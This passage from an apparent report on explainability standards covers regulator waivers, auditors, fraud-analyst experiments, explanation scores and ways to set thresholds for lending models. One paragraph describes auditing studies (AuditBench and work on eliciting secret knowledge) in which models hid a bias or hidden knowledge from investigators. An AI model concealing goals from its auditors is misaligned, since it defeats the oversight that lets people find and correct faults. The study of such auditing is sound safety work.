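The Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements, has suggested how regulators might act on this view. In its September 2025 paper, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues propose stricter explainability standards for riskier uses, such as decisions about customers, than for low-risk internal tasks. They would also let a firm use a complex model that misses the standard, on three conditions:

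- The model performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones.
- The gap in explainability is limited, given the risk of the use.
- The firm adds sufficient safeguards, such as frequent stability tests, closer monitoring, human oversight and automatic halts.

They suggest tighter limits on models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold. A regulator could allow complex models only for certain kinds of lending, or raise the output floor, which limits how far a bank's own model can reduce its capital requirement below the standard calculation.

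The proposal makes sense when the extra accuracy is valuable. Suppose the lender makes the same number of loans with either model, but 400 borrowers a year default under a simple scorecard and 340 under the complex model. Rejecting the complex model because of a small weakness in its explanations would mean 60 more defaults a year, which hurt the borrowers as well as the lender.

The second condition is harder to apply. Defaults can be counted, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues don't propose a unit for the gap in explainability, and they acknowledge that there are no universally accepted metrics for whether an explanation is correct or complete. Suppose the regulator allows a gap of ten percentage points, and the lender reports these results:

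| Measure | Standard | Complex model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs name the same top three inputs | 95% | 91% | 4 points |
| Officers catch outdated debt figures | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| SHAP and LIME name the same main reason | 90% | 60% | 30 points |

The lender qualifies on the first measure and fails on the other two, so it will choose the first if it is allowed to choose. The gaps also aren't comparable, because a 15-point fall in caught errors could lead to many wrong refusals, while a 30-point fall in agreement between methods might lead to none.

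A regulator could avoid much of this difficulty by limiting how the model is used instead. For example, the waiver might cover only loans up to $5,000 and no more than 200 applications a week, so the model could influence at most $1 million of lending a week. The proposed restrictions on capital models work similarly. Such a limit reduces the number of people a hidden fault can harm, but it doesn't protect those who still apply under the waiver.

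Other safeguards have to catch the faults that a better explanation would have exposed, and some are poorly suited to this. A stability test can't detect an outdated debt figure, because the model will make the same mistake every time. An automatic halt might stop the model after a sudden jump in refusals, but not if the fault was there from the first day. Human oversight depends partly on explanations, because an officer who can't tell why the model recommends refusal has less to compare with the bank statement. However, experiments have rarely shown that explanations help people reject wrong advice. The most suitable safeguard for this fault is to check debt figures against recent documents before the model uses them.

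A supervisor's waiver also wouldn't cancel an applicant's right to an explanation under EU data protection law.

### When the auditor chooses the method

Defenders of explanations can accept most of the case against the lender's own explanations and still object to the conclusion that explanations are weak evidence, because much of that case depends on the lender controlling how the explanations are produced. If the auditor holds a fixed copy of the model and picks the explanation method, settings and reference group, the lender can't choose whichever combination looks best. The lender could still have built the model to mislead common methods, or trained it to do well on an explanation score, so the auditor should use several methods and not reveal which ones until the lender has handed over the copy.

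Bordt and colleagues reply that full access still doesn't reveal one correct explanation. That is a serious problem for a refusal letter that has to state the reason. It matters less to an auditor, who can use an explanation as a lead and then test it. If SHAP gives an employer's name surprising weight, the auditor can change the employer on 1,000 applications and check whether the outcomes differ, losing only an afternoon if the lead is wrong.

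There is some evidence that such leads help. In one group of models in *AuditBench*, ordinary chat exposed a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics raised this to 8 of 16 by pointing the investigator towards questions about AI policy. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) also reports that an auditor was better at discovering what a model was hiding when given internal information than when given only its inputs and outputs.

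In both cases, though, other methods did better. Two of the prompt-writing tools found the bias against regulation in 15 of 16 runs. Karvonen and colleagues also found that, in four published cases where an interpretability tool had suggested the cause of strange behaviour, a language model could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore start with direct tests and a list of suspected faults, then spend what remains on explanations that might reveal faults missing from the list.

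A refused applicant can do none of this, because they have only one letter, no access to the model and no way to tell whether the lender picked the most convenient of 100 counterfactuals. The auditor can check on applicants' behalf. It can sample the letters, generate its own explanations for the same refusals, and ask the lender to account for every letter that omits an input that changes the decision when the auditor alters it.

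## Whether higher explanation scores lead operators to better decisions

Suppose the lender can choose between two attribution methods for its credit model, and one has a much higher faithfulness score. People who treat scores as a substitute for trials would expect loan officers to make fewer mistakes with that method, so the lender could use software to choose in an afternoon. People who judge explanations by their use doubt this, because an officer might not notice the difference, might ignore both explanations, or might already know what they contain.

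Few experiments directly test whether higher explanation scores lead operators to better decisions. Much of the evidence concerns whether explanations improve decisions at all, or whether higher-scoring explanations help people predict a model's outputs.

### Two experiments with fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts. The analysts approved or declined real payments to an online retailer, all of which the retailer's model had scored as uncertain. They first saw only the payment details, then also the model's risk score, and finally also the six inputs that contributed most to that score. LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (an attribution method for tree-based models) identified those inputs. Half the payments were fraudulent, so guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

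| What the analysts saw | Payments | Accuracy | Frauds caught (recall) | False alarms | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 |
| Details and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 |
| Details, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 |

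The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. The fall in accuracy was significant only at the lenient 10% level Jesus and colleagues had chosen (p = 0.08). Explanations appeared to recover most of the lost accuracy, but their advantage over the score alone wasn't significant, and neither were the differences in accuracy between the three explanation methods.

The methods often gave different reasons for the same score. On average, LIME and TreeInterpreter had fewer than two of their six inputs in common, so they were probably not equally faithful. Yet analysts' accuracy with the two methods differed by only two percentage points. Jesus and colleagues didn't measure which method was more faithful.

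Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts, but made it more like the analysts' real job:

- About 15% of the payments were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real review queue.
- Analysts could pass a suspicious payment to a senior colleague.
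- Each condition covered 500 payments.
- The main measure was money lost, because a missed fraud costs the retailer more than a false alarm.
- Two extra conditions used fake explanations. One listed random inputs, and the other listed irrelevant ones such as the last two digits of an internet address.

The money measure was:

share of revenue lost = revenue lost through wrong decisions / revenue from perfect decisions

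Approving a fraudulent $100 payment counted as a $300 loss, to account for penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud. Blocking a genuine $100 payment counted as an $80 loss: $50 for a 50% chance of losing the sale, and $30 for a 10% chance of losing $300 in future purchases.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | False alarms | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
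| Payment details | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 51.3 |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 57.7 |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 67.3 |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 65.6 |
| Details, score and random inputs | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 56.3 |
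| Details, score and irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 62.2 |

The score again made the analysts faster, but this time it also made them more accurate, reversing the most striking result of the first experiment. Explanations again produced no significant gain over the score alone, and taken together they significantly slowed the analysts down. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the earlier gain in accuracy from explanations as significant, but Jesus and colleagues had reported that it wasn't, so the two experiments agree on explanations more than the second paper suggests.

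The table also shows why accuracy was a poor measure for this task. Analysts were most accurate with LIME but lost the most revenue with it, although these differences could be due to chance. Approving every payment would have given about 85% accuracy, higher than the analysts achieved in any condition.

The fake explanations, which listed random inputs, would do badly on almost any faithfulness test, yet analysts lost about as much revenue with them as with the real ones. The analysts did notice that something was wrong, since they rated the available information much lower, but this didn't measurably change their decisions.

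This is strong evidence that faithfulness made little difference to these three analysts, but weaker evidence about operators in general. The analysts saw SHAP before the other explanations and the fake ones last, so they may have learned to ignore explanations by the time they saw the fake ones. Each condition had only about 75 frauds, so a catch rate of 49% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

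### Scores and performance on the same explanations

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, studied heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered most to a model. They calculated scores for how well each heatmap matched a box that a person had drawn around the object, and asked 320 members of the public to judge whether the model had labelled images correctly. For one heatmap method on images of everyday things, the correlations between the scores and people's accuracy ranged from 0.15 to 0.22. For that method on dog breeds, and for a second method on both sets of images, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. Even a correlation of 0.22 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy.

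These scores measured location rather than faithfulness. If a model recognises a wolf by the snow behind it, a faithful heatmap should highlight the snow, so it will get a poor location score. The correlations are therefore good evidence against using location scores as a substitute for trials, but they provide little evidence about faithfulness scores.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) measured faithfulness with a removal test on the pixels that each heatmap ranked highest. They recruited 1,150 people, who studied a model's answers with or without heatmaps and then predicted its answers to new images. Across six heatmap methods and three sets of images, they described the relationship between faithfulness and how much the heatmaps helped as weak and possibly negative, though they plotted it without giving a coefficient. The methods also differed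 in appearance and complexity, which could have hidden a benefit from faithfulness.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided that problem by changing only the correctness of the explanation. They showed 200 people wavy lines that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. The class depended on whether one short stretch of the line contained an added peak or an added valley, but the rest of the line had similar bumps, so people needed the highlighting to find the right stretch. The researchers then moved the highlighting partly off target. After 20 practice examples with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 new lines:

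| Highlighting on the right stretch | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, probably because accuracy was already close to the 50% that guessing would produce. The comparison between 100% and 85% correctness was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7.

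This experiment is the strongest evidence here for direct scoring, because only correctness varied and people's performance changed with it. Correct highlighting showed people where to look, but they still had to work out what to look for, and only 23 of the 51 who received it predicted at least 80% of the answers.

Colin and Baer both tested predictions rather than decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which success at predicting a model didn't indicate whether explanations would help people with the real task. The lender could reasonably discard a method with a very low faithfulness score. But if two methods both score fairly well, it has little reason to expect the higher-scoring one to lead to better decisions, and should test both with its officers.

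### User ratings and performance

Ratings are no better as a substitute. In Baer and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the people shown the least accurate highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although that group as a whole did barely better than guessing. Correlations between ratings and performance ranged from 0.28 to 0.43 when the highlighting was fully correct, but were mostly close to zero otherwise. The ratings were therefore least informative when the explanations were misleading, which is when the lender would most need a warning.

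The professional analysts' impressions were also a poor guide to their performance. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that analysts felt sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, but their decisions were no better with LIME. In the earlier experiment, analysts rated TreeInterpreter most favourably but were slightly less accurate with it than with the other two methods.

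Computed scores don't reliably predict people's ratings either, so the lender would have to ask officers to find out whether they like a screen. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) reports that automated scores for counterfactuals generally correlated weakly with people's ratings, and that combining several scores didn't reliably help. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (2024) reports a rather weak correlation between ratings of image explanations and ROAD, a computed faithfulness score.

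### The average effect of explanations

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies from 27 articles. The meta-analysis covered tasks with right and wrong answers, and expressed each effect as a standardised mean difference:

standardised mean difference = difference between two groups' average accuracy / standard deviation of accuracy

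| Comparison | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If the standard deviation of loan officers' accuracy were ten percentage points, the effects would be gains of 5.2 and 0.9 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the AI's prediction. Adding the explanation would produce about 18 more correct decisions across the lender's 2,000 weekly applications.

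Even that may be too optimistic. In the comparison with AI alone, the effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias but only 0.05, and not statistically significant, in those with a low risk. The average effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance.

Showing that explanations improve decisions requires comparing a model with explanations to the same model without them. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists used recorded surgery data to identify patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The evidence suggested that a model with SHAP explanations could improve their decisions, but nobody tested the model without SHAP, so the predictions alone could have produced the entire benefit.

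Haag's meta-analysis excludes experiments in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, which rules out designs like those of the two fraud experiments. It also doesn't compare high-scoring explanations with low-scoring ones. Its results suggest that improving a score is likely to bring only a small gain on average, but some screens could still help a lot.

### Scores that warn readers about wrong answers

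A score can improve decisions if people see it and it reflects something they can't check themselves. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) studied AI models that answer questions about images for users who can't see the images, such as blind people. They cite four earlier papers as evidence that written explanations can mislead people when a model's answer is wrong. In their own example, a model answers that a photo was taken at noon, and its explanation mentions a clock and the position of the sun. The explanation sounds convincing, but the right answer was "afternoon".

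He and colleagues calculated two scores for each explanation. For visual fidelity, OpenAI's GPT-4o turned the explanation into yes/no questions about the image and then answered them from the image. The score was the share of claims that passed, which was 0.50 for the photo. The other score, contrastiveness, measures whether the explanation supports the model's answer better than the alternatives:

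contrastiveness = support for the model's answer / total support for all possible answers

The explanation supported "noon" with a probability of 0.98 but also "afternoon" with 0.72, and gave the other options almost no support. Its contrastiveness was therefore about 0.98 / 1.71 = 0.57. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29.

Participants judged whether the model's answers were right without seeing the images. Showing them the combined score beside the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them 15.4 points less likely to believe wrong answers. These results are much more encouraging than those for heatmaps, probably because the scores contained evidence about whether the answer was right. Visual fidelity, unlike faithfulness, compares an explanation with the image rather than only with the model.

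The lender could use a similar check when a language model summarises an applicant's documents. Software could compare each claim in the summary with the bank statements and show the officer which claims it couldn't confirm. The lender would first have to test whether low scores identify bad summaries. On a set of photos taken by blind people, the combined score was slightly lower for GPT-4o's right answers than for its wrong ones, so it could have misled users.

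### Why the results differ

Task difficulty affects whether people can use an explanation. In a study by Nguyen and colleagues, the model alone was 80.8% accurate on images of everyday objects. People who saw the model's confidence in each answer reached 84.8%, and the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8%. On dog breeds, the model alone was 81.1% accurate, and people with heatmaps did worse. Most people can recognize a kettle, but a heatmap over a dog's head doesn't help someone who can't tell the breeds apart.

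Colin and colleagues also found that heatmaps helped people predict one model's answers but not another's. After three practice sessions, people who had used the best heatmaps predicted 84.1% of a husky-or-wolf model's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had practised without any. The heatmaps showed that the model was relying on the background. None of the heatmap methods helped when the model had to distinguish two similar kinds of fox, because a highlighted ear doesn't show which feature of the ear matters.

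The form of an explanation partly determines whether people can verify the model's answer. For dog breeds, Nguyen and colleagues also tried showing three similar photos of the breed the model had named. People with these photos reached 82.9% accuracy, slightly better than the model alone, because they could compare the dogs for themselves. But when the researchers altered the dog photos to fool the model, both heatmaps and similar photos tended to make people accept its mistakes.

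An explanation also has to tell people something they don't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments in which an AI helped people judge texts. All three explanations reliably helped people identify deceptive writing, but explanations hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they gave people little new information. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the fraud model similarly relied on signals the analysts could already see. The lender's officers may gain little from reading that debt repayments are high when the application already shows this.

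**Time pressure** makes any delay from adding information to the screen more harmful. In the second fraud experiment, SHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision. For a lender handling 2,000 loan applications a week, the same delay would add about nine hours of work. Haag notes that explanations of why a model gave its answer have produced little or no benefit in some rapid classification tasks, and cites an experiment on toxic online comments. Shorter explanations may be better for hurried staff. Haag reports that the 271 prospective physicians studied in Herm (2023), *Impact of explainable AI on cognitive load*, performed better and with less mental effort when explanations covered why the model gave an answer than when they contained more information. Neither fraud experiment compared different time limits, so it is unclear how much time pressure affected the analysts' results.

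**The relative skill of the person and the model** determines how much an explanation could improve decisions. Suppose a credit model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a loan officer working alone would be right in 70. The officer would get 90 right by accepting every recommendation. If an explanation leads the officer to overrule five of the ten wrong recommendations but also six of the 90 right ones, the total falls to 89. A more faithful explanation might not help, because an accurate account of a wrong recommendation can look as reasonable as one of a right recommendation. It would help if the officer had information the model lacked, such as a recent bank statement, and the explanation showed which input to check against it.

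## How a threshold can be justified

Suppose the lender's data team scores the faithfulness of every explanation from 0 to 1, and a member of the model-risk committee proposes a minimum of 0.8. Another member asks why it shouldn't be 0.7. The committee needs a reason for its choice that an auditor can check. Higher scores don't reliably lead to better decisions, so it isn't enough to say that a higher minimum is safer. A stricter minimum also costs money if the lender has to change its software or send more applications to senior staff.

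Committees usually get such a number in one of four ways, and each depends on an assumption that may be false:

| Source of the number | What the committee does | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation | Asks specialists what score is acceptable | Specialists know what a given score means in practice |
| Past scores | Fails the lowest 5%, for example | Most past explanations were good enough |
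| Panel on borderline cases | Asks judges how a barely competent person would perform | Judges can picture that person and roughly agree |
| Task results or costs | Looks for the score above which people miss few enough errors | The score predicts how people will perform |

### Expert consultation

*TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a fraud model that processes 50,000 transactions a day. Compliance staff, outside lawyers, technical staff and business managers spent four weeks agreeing on minimum explanation scores of 0.75 in general and 0.90 for transactions above $10,000. These were sensible people to ask, since lawyers know which refusals a customer can contest and technical staff know what the software can achieve. But Pathak links 0.75 to banking regulation in general rather than to a rule that specifies a number, so another group might have agreed on 0.70. Pathak suggests that organisations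 could eventually pool their audit results to learn which scores tend to precede a regulator's criticism.

Experts can also start from benchmark results. Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, tested eight explanation methods on graph neural networks, which learn from connections such as payments between accounts. Several of the researchers work for the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. Their faithfulness measure runs a removal test in the explanation's order of importance, then repeats it in random order:

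pertinence = share of steps at which the explanation's order lowers the model's output more than a random order does

A random ranking should score about 0.5, which is a clear reason to reject an explanation that scores less. Nerini and colleagues recommend at least 0.6 for most purposes, but that threshold is based on their judgement of what good methods achieved, not on a comparable baseline.

Nerini and colleagues' advice on stability shows how uncertain judgements about thresholds can be. They call scores of 0.95 or more suitable for regulatory reporting and scores from 0.80 to 0.95 acceptable for internal work. In the next paragraph, they recommend a threshold of 0.80 or higher for high-stakes uses such as fraud detection, where auditors may examine the explanations. A bank could justify either 0.80 or 0.95 from the same page, although they also say that firms should adapt the numbers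 to their own use.

A committee can at least check how much its results would change if the threshold were slightly higher or lower. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (2026) scores the reasons a language model gives when it passes a financial decision to a person. It counts a reason as inadequate if the reason scores below 0.3 for specific detail or for explaining why the model couldn't decide, and reports that the results were stable for any floor between 0.2 and 0.4. The lender could run the same test by counting how many more of its 2,000 weekly explanations would pass if it lowered its minimum from 0.80 to 0.75. If only ten more would pass, the committee can settle on either number, but if 600 more would, it needs better evidence than a vote to justify its choice.

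### A percentile of past scores

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues, 2025) describes REX, a program that withholds a prediction when its explanation looks poor and leaves the decision to a person. The paper suggests setting the cut-off so that the number of withheld cases matches what staff can handle, or so that the share of cases withheld matches the share of poor explanations in past data.

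If the lender's senior officers have time to review 100 extra applications a week, the first approach would send them the 5% whose explanations score lowest. This is a practical way to ration their time, but it doesn't show that the other 95% of explanations are good enough. If a software fault halved every score, a cut-off that the lender recalculates each week would still pass 1,900 explanations. Fixing the cut-off at last year's 5th percentile would expose the fault, but it would also accept any weakness that was already common last year.

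The experiments with REX have a similar limit. Stradiotti and colleagues labelled the least faithful 10% and the least stable 10% of explanations as poor, along with any that seemed implausible. Other percentages gave similar results. The experiments show that REX was good at finding the worst explanations in a set, but not that an explanation just above the cut-off was acceptable. Examiners face the same problem when they pass a fixed share of candidates. *AI-Assisted Angoff Standard Setting for Multiple-Choice Examinations in Medical Education* warns that comparing candidates with each other risks passing incompetent ones and failing competent ones.

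### A panel that judges borderline cases

Many examiners use the Angoff method instead. Judges imagine candidates who only just deserve to pass and estimate what percentage of them would answer each question correctly. The pass mark is the sum of the average estimates for each question.

The lender could use this method to set a pass mark for a test of whether officers understand an explanation. In this invented example, three senior officers estimate how barely competent loan officers would do on five questions about a refusal:

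| Question | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which input raised the estimate most? | 95% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Which document would confirm that input? | 80% | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| What change would have led to approval? | 70% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Which inputs made little difference? | 65% | 55% | 45% | 55% |
| For which applicants is the model unreliable? | 50% | 40% | 30% | 40% |
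| **Expected correct answers** | **3.60** | **3.15** | **2.85** | **3.20** |

The pass mark is 3.2, so an officer needs four correct answers. Without Judge A, the average would have been 3.0 and three correct answers would have been enough. Three judges are too few to set a pass mark, and the committee should check how much the result changes when it leaves out each judge in turn.

Choosing the judges therefore needs as much care as calculating the threshold. *Standard setting for dental knowledge tests* recommends a panel with varied expertise, experience and strictness, whose members know the subject and what candidates should have learned. Judges can also revise their estimates. *Establishing performance standards for child development* describes a panel of 15 experts from 13 countries who worked in two rounds and set separate cut-offs for children of different ages. In an earlier pilot,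 experts generally preferred to answer yes or no for each item, but most thought percentages gave more consistent results.

A pass mark for officers can't be converted into a minimum faithfulness score, because the two measure different things. To set a minimum faithfulness score, the judges would need to look at real explanations. *A Comparative Study of Standard-Setting Methods* (Livingston and Zieky, 1983) compared the Angoff method with methods that need different kinds of judgement, including the contrasting-groups method. In that method, judges sort real candidates into competent and not competent, and the examiners choose the score that best separates the two groups. The lender's senior officers could sort 60 explanations into usable and unusable without seeing the scores. This is easier than imagining a borderline case, but officers might call a fluent explanation usable even if it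 is unfaithful, so the data team should check the "usable" pile for errors before calculating the cut-off.

### A cut-off based on errors caught

The lender can also work backwards from the result it wants. Suppose it plants wrong recommendations among past applications and records how many the officers catch. These figures are invented:

| Faithfulness score of the explanation | Model errors that officers catch |
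|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 60% |
| Above 0.8 | 75% |

The committee decides that officers must catch at least 70% of errors. Only the top band meets this requirement, which suggests a threshold of 0.8. This method helps because the committee can debate the 70%, which its members understand, instead of the 0.8, which means little to anyone outside the data team.

However, the evidence may be weaker than the table suggests. If officers caught 75 of 100 errors in the top band, the margin of error is:

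margin = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 100) = 8.5 percentage points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 66.5% to 83.5%, so the trial hasn't established that officers catch at least 70% of errors. At the same catch rate, the lender would need about 289 errors to raise the lower end to 70%. If 20% of recommendations are wrong, the trial would need about 1,445 applications, all with explanations that score above 0.8.

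The committee should decide before the trial whether the measured rate or the lower end of the interval has to reach 70%. The second rule is much stricter. If officers catch 72% of errors with a screen, it would meet the first rule more often than not, but would typically need a trial with about 1,940 errors to meet the second. The lender could reasonably use the stricter rule for automatic approval and let a screen that meets only the first rule run on small loans while officers collect more data.

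A wide band can also hide poor results in part of its range. Suppose officers catch 65% of errors when the score is between 0.8 and 0.9 and 85% when it is higher. With equal numbers of errors in each range, the average is still 75%, but a threshold of 0.8 accepts many explanations that leave officers below the target. Narrower bands would show this, but each would need its own large sample.

The score may also have no effect on how many errors officers catch. Explanations of simple applications might score highly because the model treats those applications simply, and officers might catch more errors in them even without an explanation. The lender should therefore show the same applications to different officers, giving some a high-scoring explanation and others a low-scoring one. The earlier experiment, in which fraud analysts did about as well with random explanations, suggests that the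 difference could be small. If the catch rate is the same in every band, this method gives no basis for a minimum score, and the committee should set its threshold on the catch rate itself.

### Costs and stakes

The committee still has to justify the 70%, and it can do this by comparing the cost of a missed error with the cost of preventing one. Suppose a senior officer can review any application for $35 and catches 90% of the model's errors. The average saving from a review is:

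saving = share of recommendations that are wrong × (senior officer's catch rate − loan officer's catch rate) × cost of a missed error

With 20% of recommendations wrong in every band, the invented catch rates give these savings:

| Faithfulness score | Saving if a missed error costs $400 | Saving if it costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | $40 | $100 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | $24 | $60 |
| Above 0.8 | $12 | $30 |

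For small loans, where an error costs $400, a $35 review is worth paying for only when the score is below 0.6. For larger loans, it is worth paying for whenever the score is below 0.8. The lender can therefore justify two thresholds with the same evidence and explain the difference to an auditor.

The result depends heavily on whose losses the lender counts. A wrong refusal might cost the lender $400 in interest and leave the applicant without a car they need for work. If the lender leaves out the applicant's loss, the thresholds will be too low. A committee can't price that loss exactly, but it can test whether doubling its estimate changes the thresholds.

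Some financial firms already set stricter standards when the stakes are higher. One of the 20 professionals Evite and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025 certifies AI systems and divides their autonomy into four levels. Systems that are riskier and need a deeper audit trail must have more rigorous explanations. The interviewee also adapts the detail to the reader. A customer might learn only that their balance is too low, while an auditor who traces the decision back through earlier steps gets a more technical account. The Financial Stability Institute uses similar reasoning when it proposes stricter standards for decisions about customers.

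Other interviewees described limits on how strict a threshold can be. Investigators of financial crime had one to three days to clear a case, so they could tolerate slow explanations better than customer-service staff could. Another participant said searching for counterfactuals in a large model is very expensive. Evite and colleagues found that their interviewees generally treated speed and cost as constraints, and accuracy and legal compliance as conditions a system had to meet before anyone considered using it.

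How strict a threshold is can also depend on how closely the regulator supervises firms. One interviewee described the local regime as still weak and was rarely asked how a model worked. Weak oversight may explain why a firm has a low threshold, but it doesn't justify one, because wrongly denying an applicant a $15,000 loan does no less harm where the regulator is relaxed.

Evite and colleagues want explanation requirements to depend on the model's risk, audience and use, and suggest that regulators require firms to justify their choices in advance. This is good advice, but the evidence comes from interviews, which can't show that stricter standards reduced errors. Most participants also worked in Europe, where regulation may have made them more concerned with explanations than people elsewhere.

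### Separate thresholds for each role

Officers, auditors and committee members use explanations for different decisions, so an explanation can work well for one role and badly for another. In this invented assessment, the lender gives each role its own measure and threshold:

| Role | Measure | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officers | Model errors caught | 70% | 45% |
| Audit firm | Planted faults found | 80% | 90% |
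| Model-risk committee | Past decisions that somebody can reconstruct from the record | 90% | 96% |

The average result is 77%. A lender that required an average of 75% would approve the system even though its officers miss more than half of the model's errors. The auditors' good result doesn't make up for this, since they visit once a year and the officers handle 2,000 applications a week. Weighting the roles differently wouldn't fully solve the problem, because high scores for the other roles could still lift the average above the threshold when one role fails.

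*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) discusses the same problem in tests of how well people use AI, and contrasts a weighted total with a non-compensatory rule, which requires enough evidence in each area. In its example, a high score for knowledge shouldn't cancel the mistake of giving an AI system permission to change files during a task that only involves reading them. The review doesn't estimate how often either rule would give the wrong result, so it supports separate minimums by argument rather than by experiment.

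A compromise is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* uses a geometric mean for one of its measures, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. A single zero makes the result zero. But the geometric mean of the lender's three results is 73%, only two points short of 75%, so a serious failure looks like a narrow one. With separate thresholds, the committee can see exactly what is wrong.

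Separate minimums make it more likely that a good system fails by chance. If an adequate system has a 5% chance of failing each test, it will fail at least one of ten independent tests about 40% of the time. The lender can reduce this risk by using larger samples, or by repeating only the failed test and combining the new results with the original ones.

### Averages and minimums for groups

Averages can also hide poor explanations for particular groups of applicants. Suppose 95% of applicants get refusal letters with an average of four accurate reasons, and the other 5% get an average of two. The overall average is 3.9, so the lender would pass a threshold of three while giving one group half as many accurate reasons.

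In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) tested whether language models explain the same decision differently to different people. Each of 80 prompts described a case in hiring, medical triage, credit or law and stated the decision. Veldanda changed only a detail such as the person's name, gender or age, and asked five models to explain the decision for both versions. Software compared the resulting 400 pairs of explanations on eight measures, including length, tone and the number of distinct reasons.

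The two explanations in a pair differed in length by 29.9 words on average, but the median difference was 13.5. A minority of pairs with very large differences raised the average. Qwen3 32B, for example, sometimes gave one person fewer than ten words and the other several paragraphs. Its average difference was 74.0 words, compared with 12.6 for LLaMA 3.3 70B.

Those figures ignore direction. Veldanda also reports which group got more:

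| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3 | +1.25 |
| Racial minorities compared with white people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older people compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55 |

If the lender averaged these results, the longer explanations for women would partly hide the shorter ones for Muslims. The evidence is stronger for women, for whom the differences in reasons and words were both statistically significant. For Muslims, only the difference in reasons was significant, and it came from just eight prompts.

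The study gives weaker support for its claim that all eight measures showed significant disparities. Veldanda tested whether the absolute size of the gap was greater than zero. Almost any two different texts differ in length, so this test would probably be significant even if the models treated every group equally. Comparing two names from the same group would show how much difference to expect from a harmless change. Nobody rated the explanations either, and a longer one may simply be padded.

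The study is still a good reason to check groups separately. Telling two of the models to ignore personal characteristics, or to explain decisions equally well to everyone, didn't significantly reduce the differences in length, so the lender can't assume that an instruction will fix a gap.

The type of decision can matter as much as the group. In Pathak's fraud system, 23% of sampled decisions fell below the required explanation score, but the figure for transactions above $10,000 was 62%. The exact split is doubtful because Pathak attributes 18 of the 23 percentage points to these transactions, but they made up only 12% of the volume, and 62% of 12% is about seven points. Even so, an overall threshold would have missed the high failure rate among the largest transactions.

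A minimum for each group can apply to the group's average or to individual explanations. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, distinguish a limit that every item has to meet from one that a stated fraction may exceed. The lender could require that, in every group, at least 95% of refusal letters give two accurate reasons. This is more protective than a group average, because a few very long letters can't offset many empty ones, and more realistic than a rule that a single bad letter would break.

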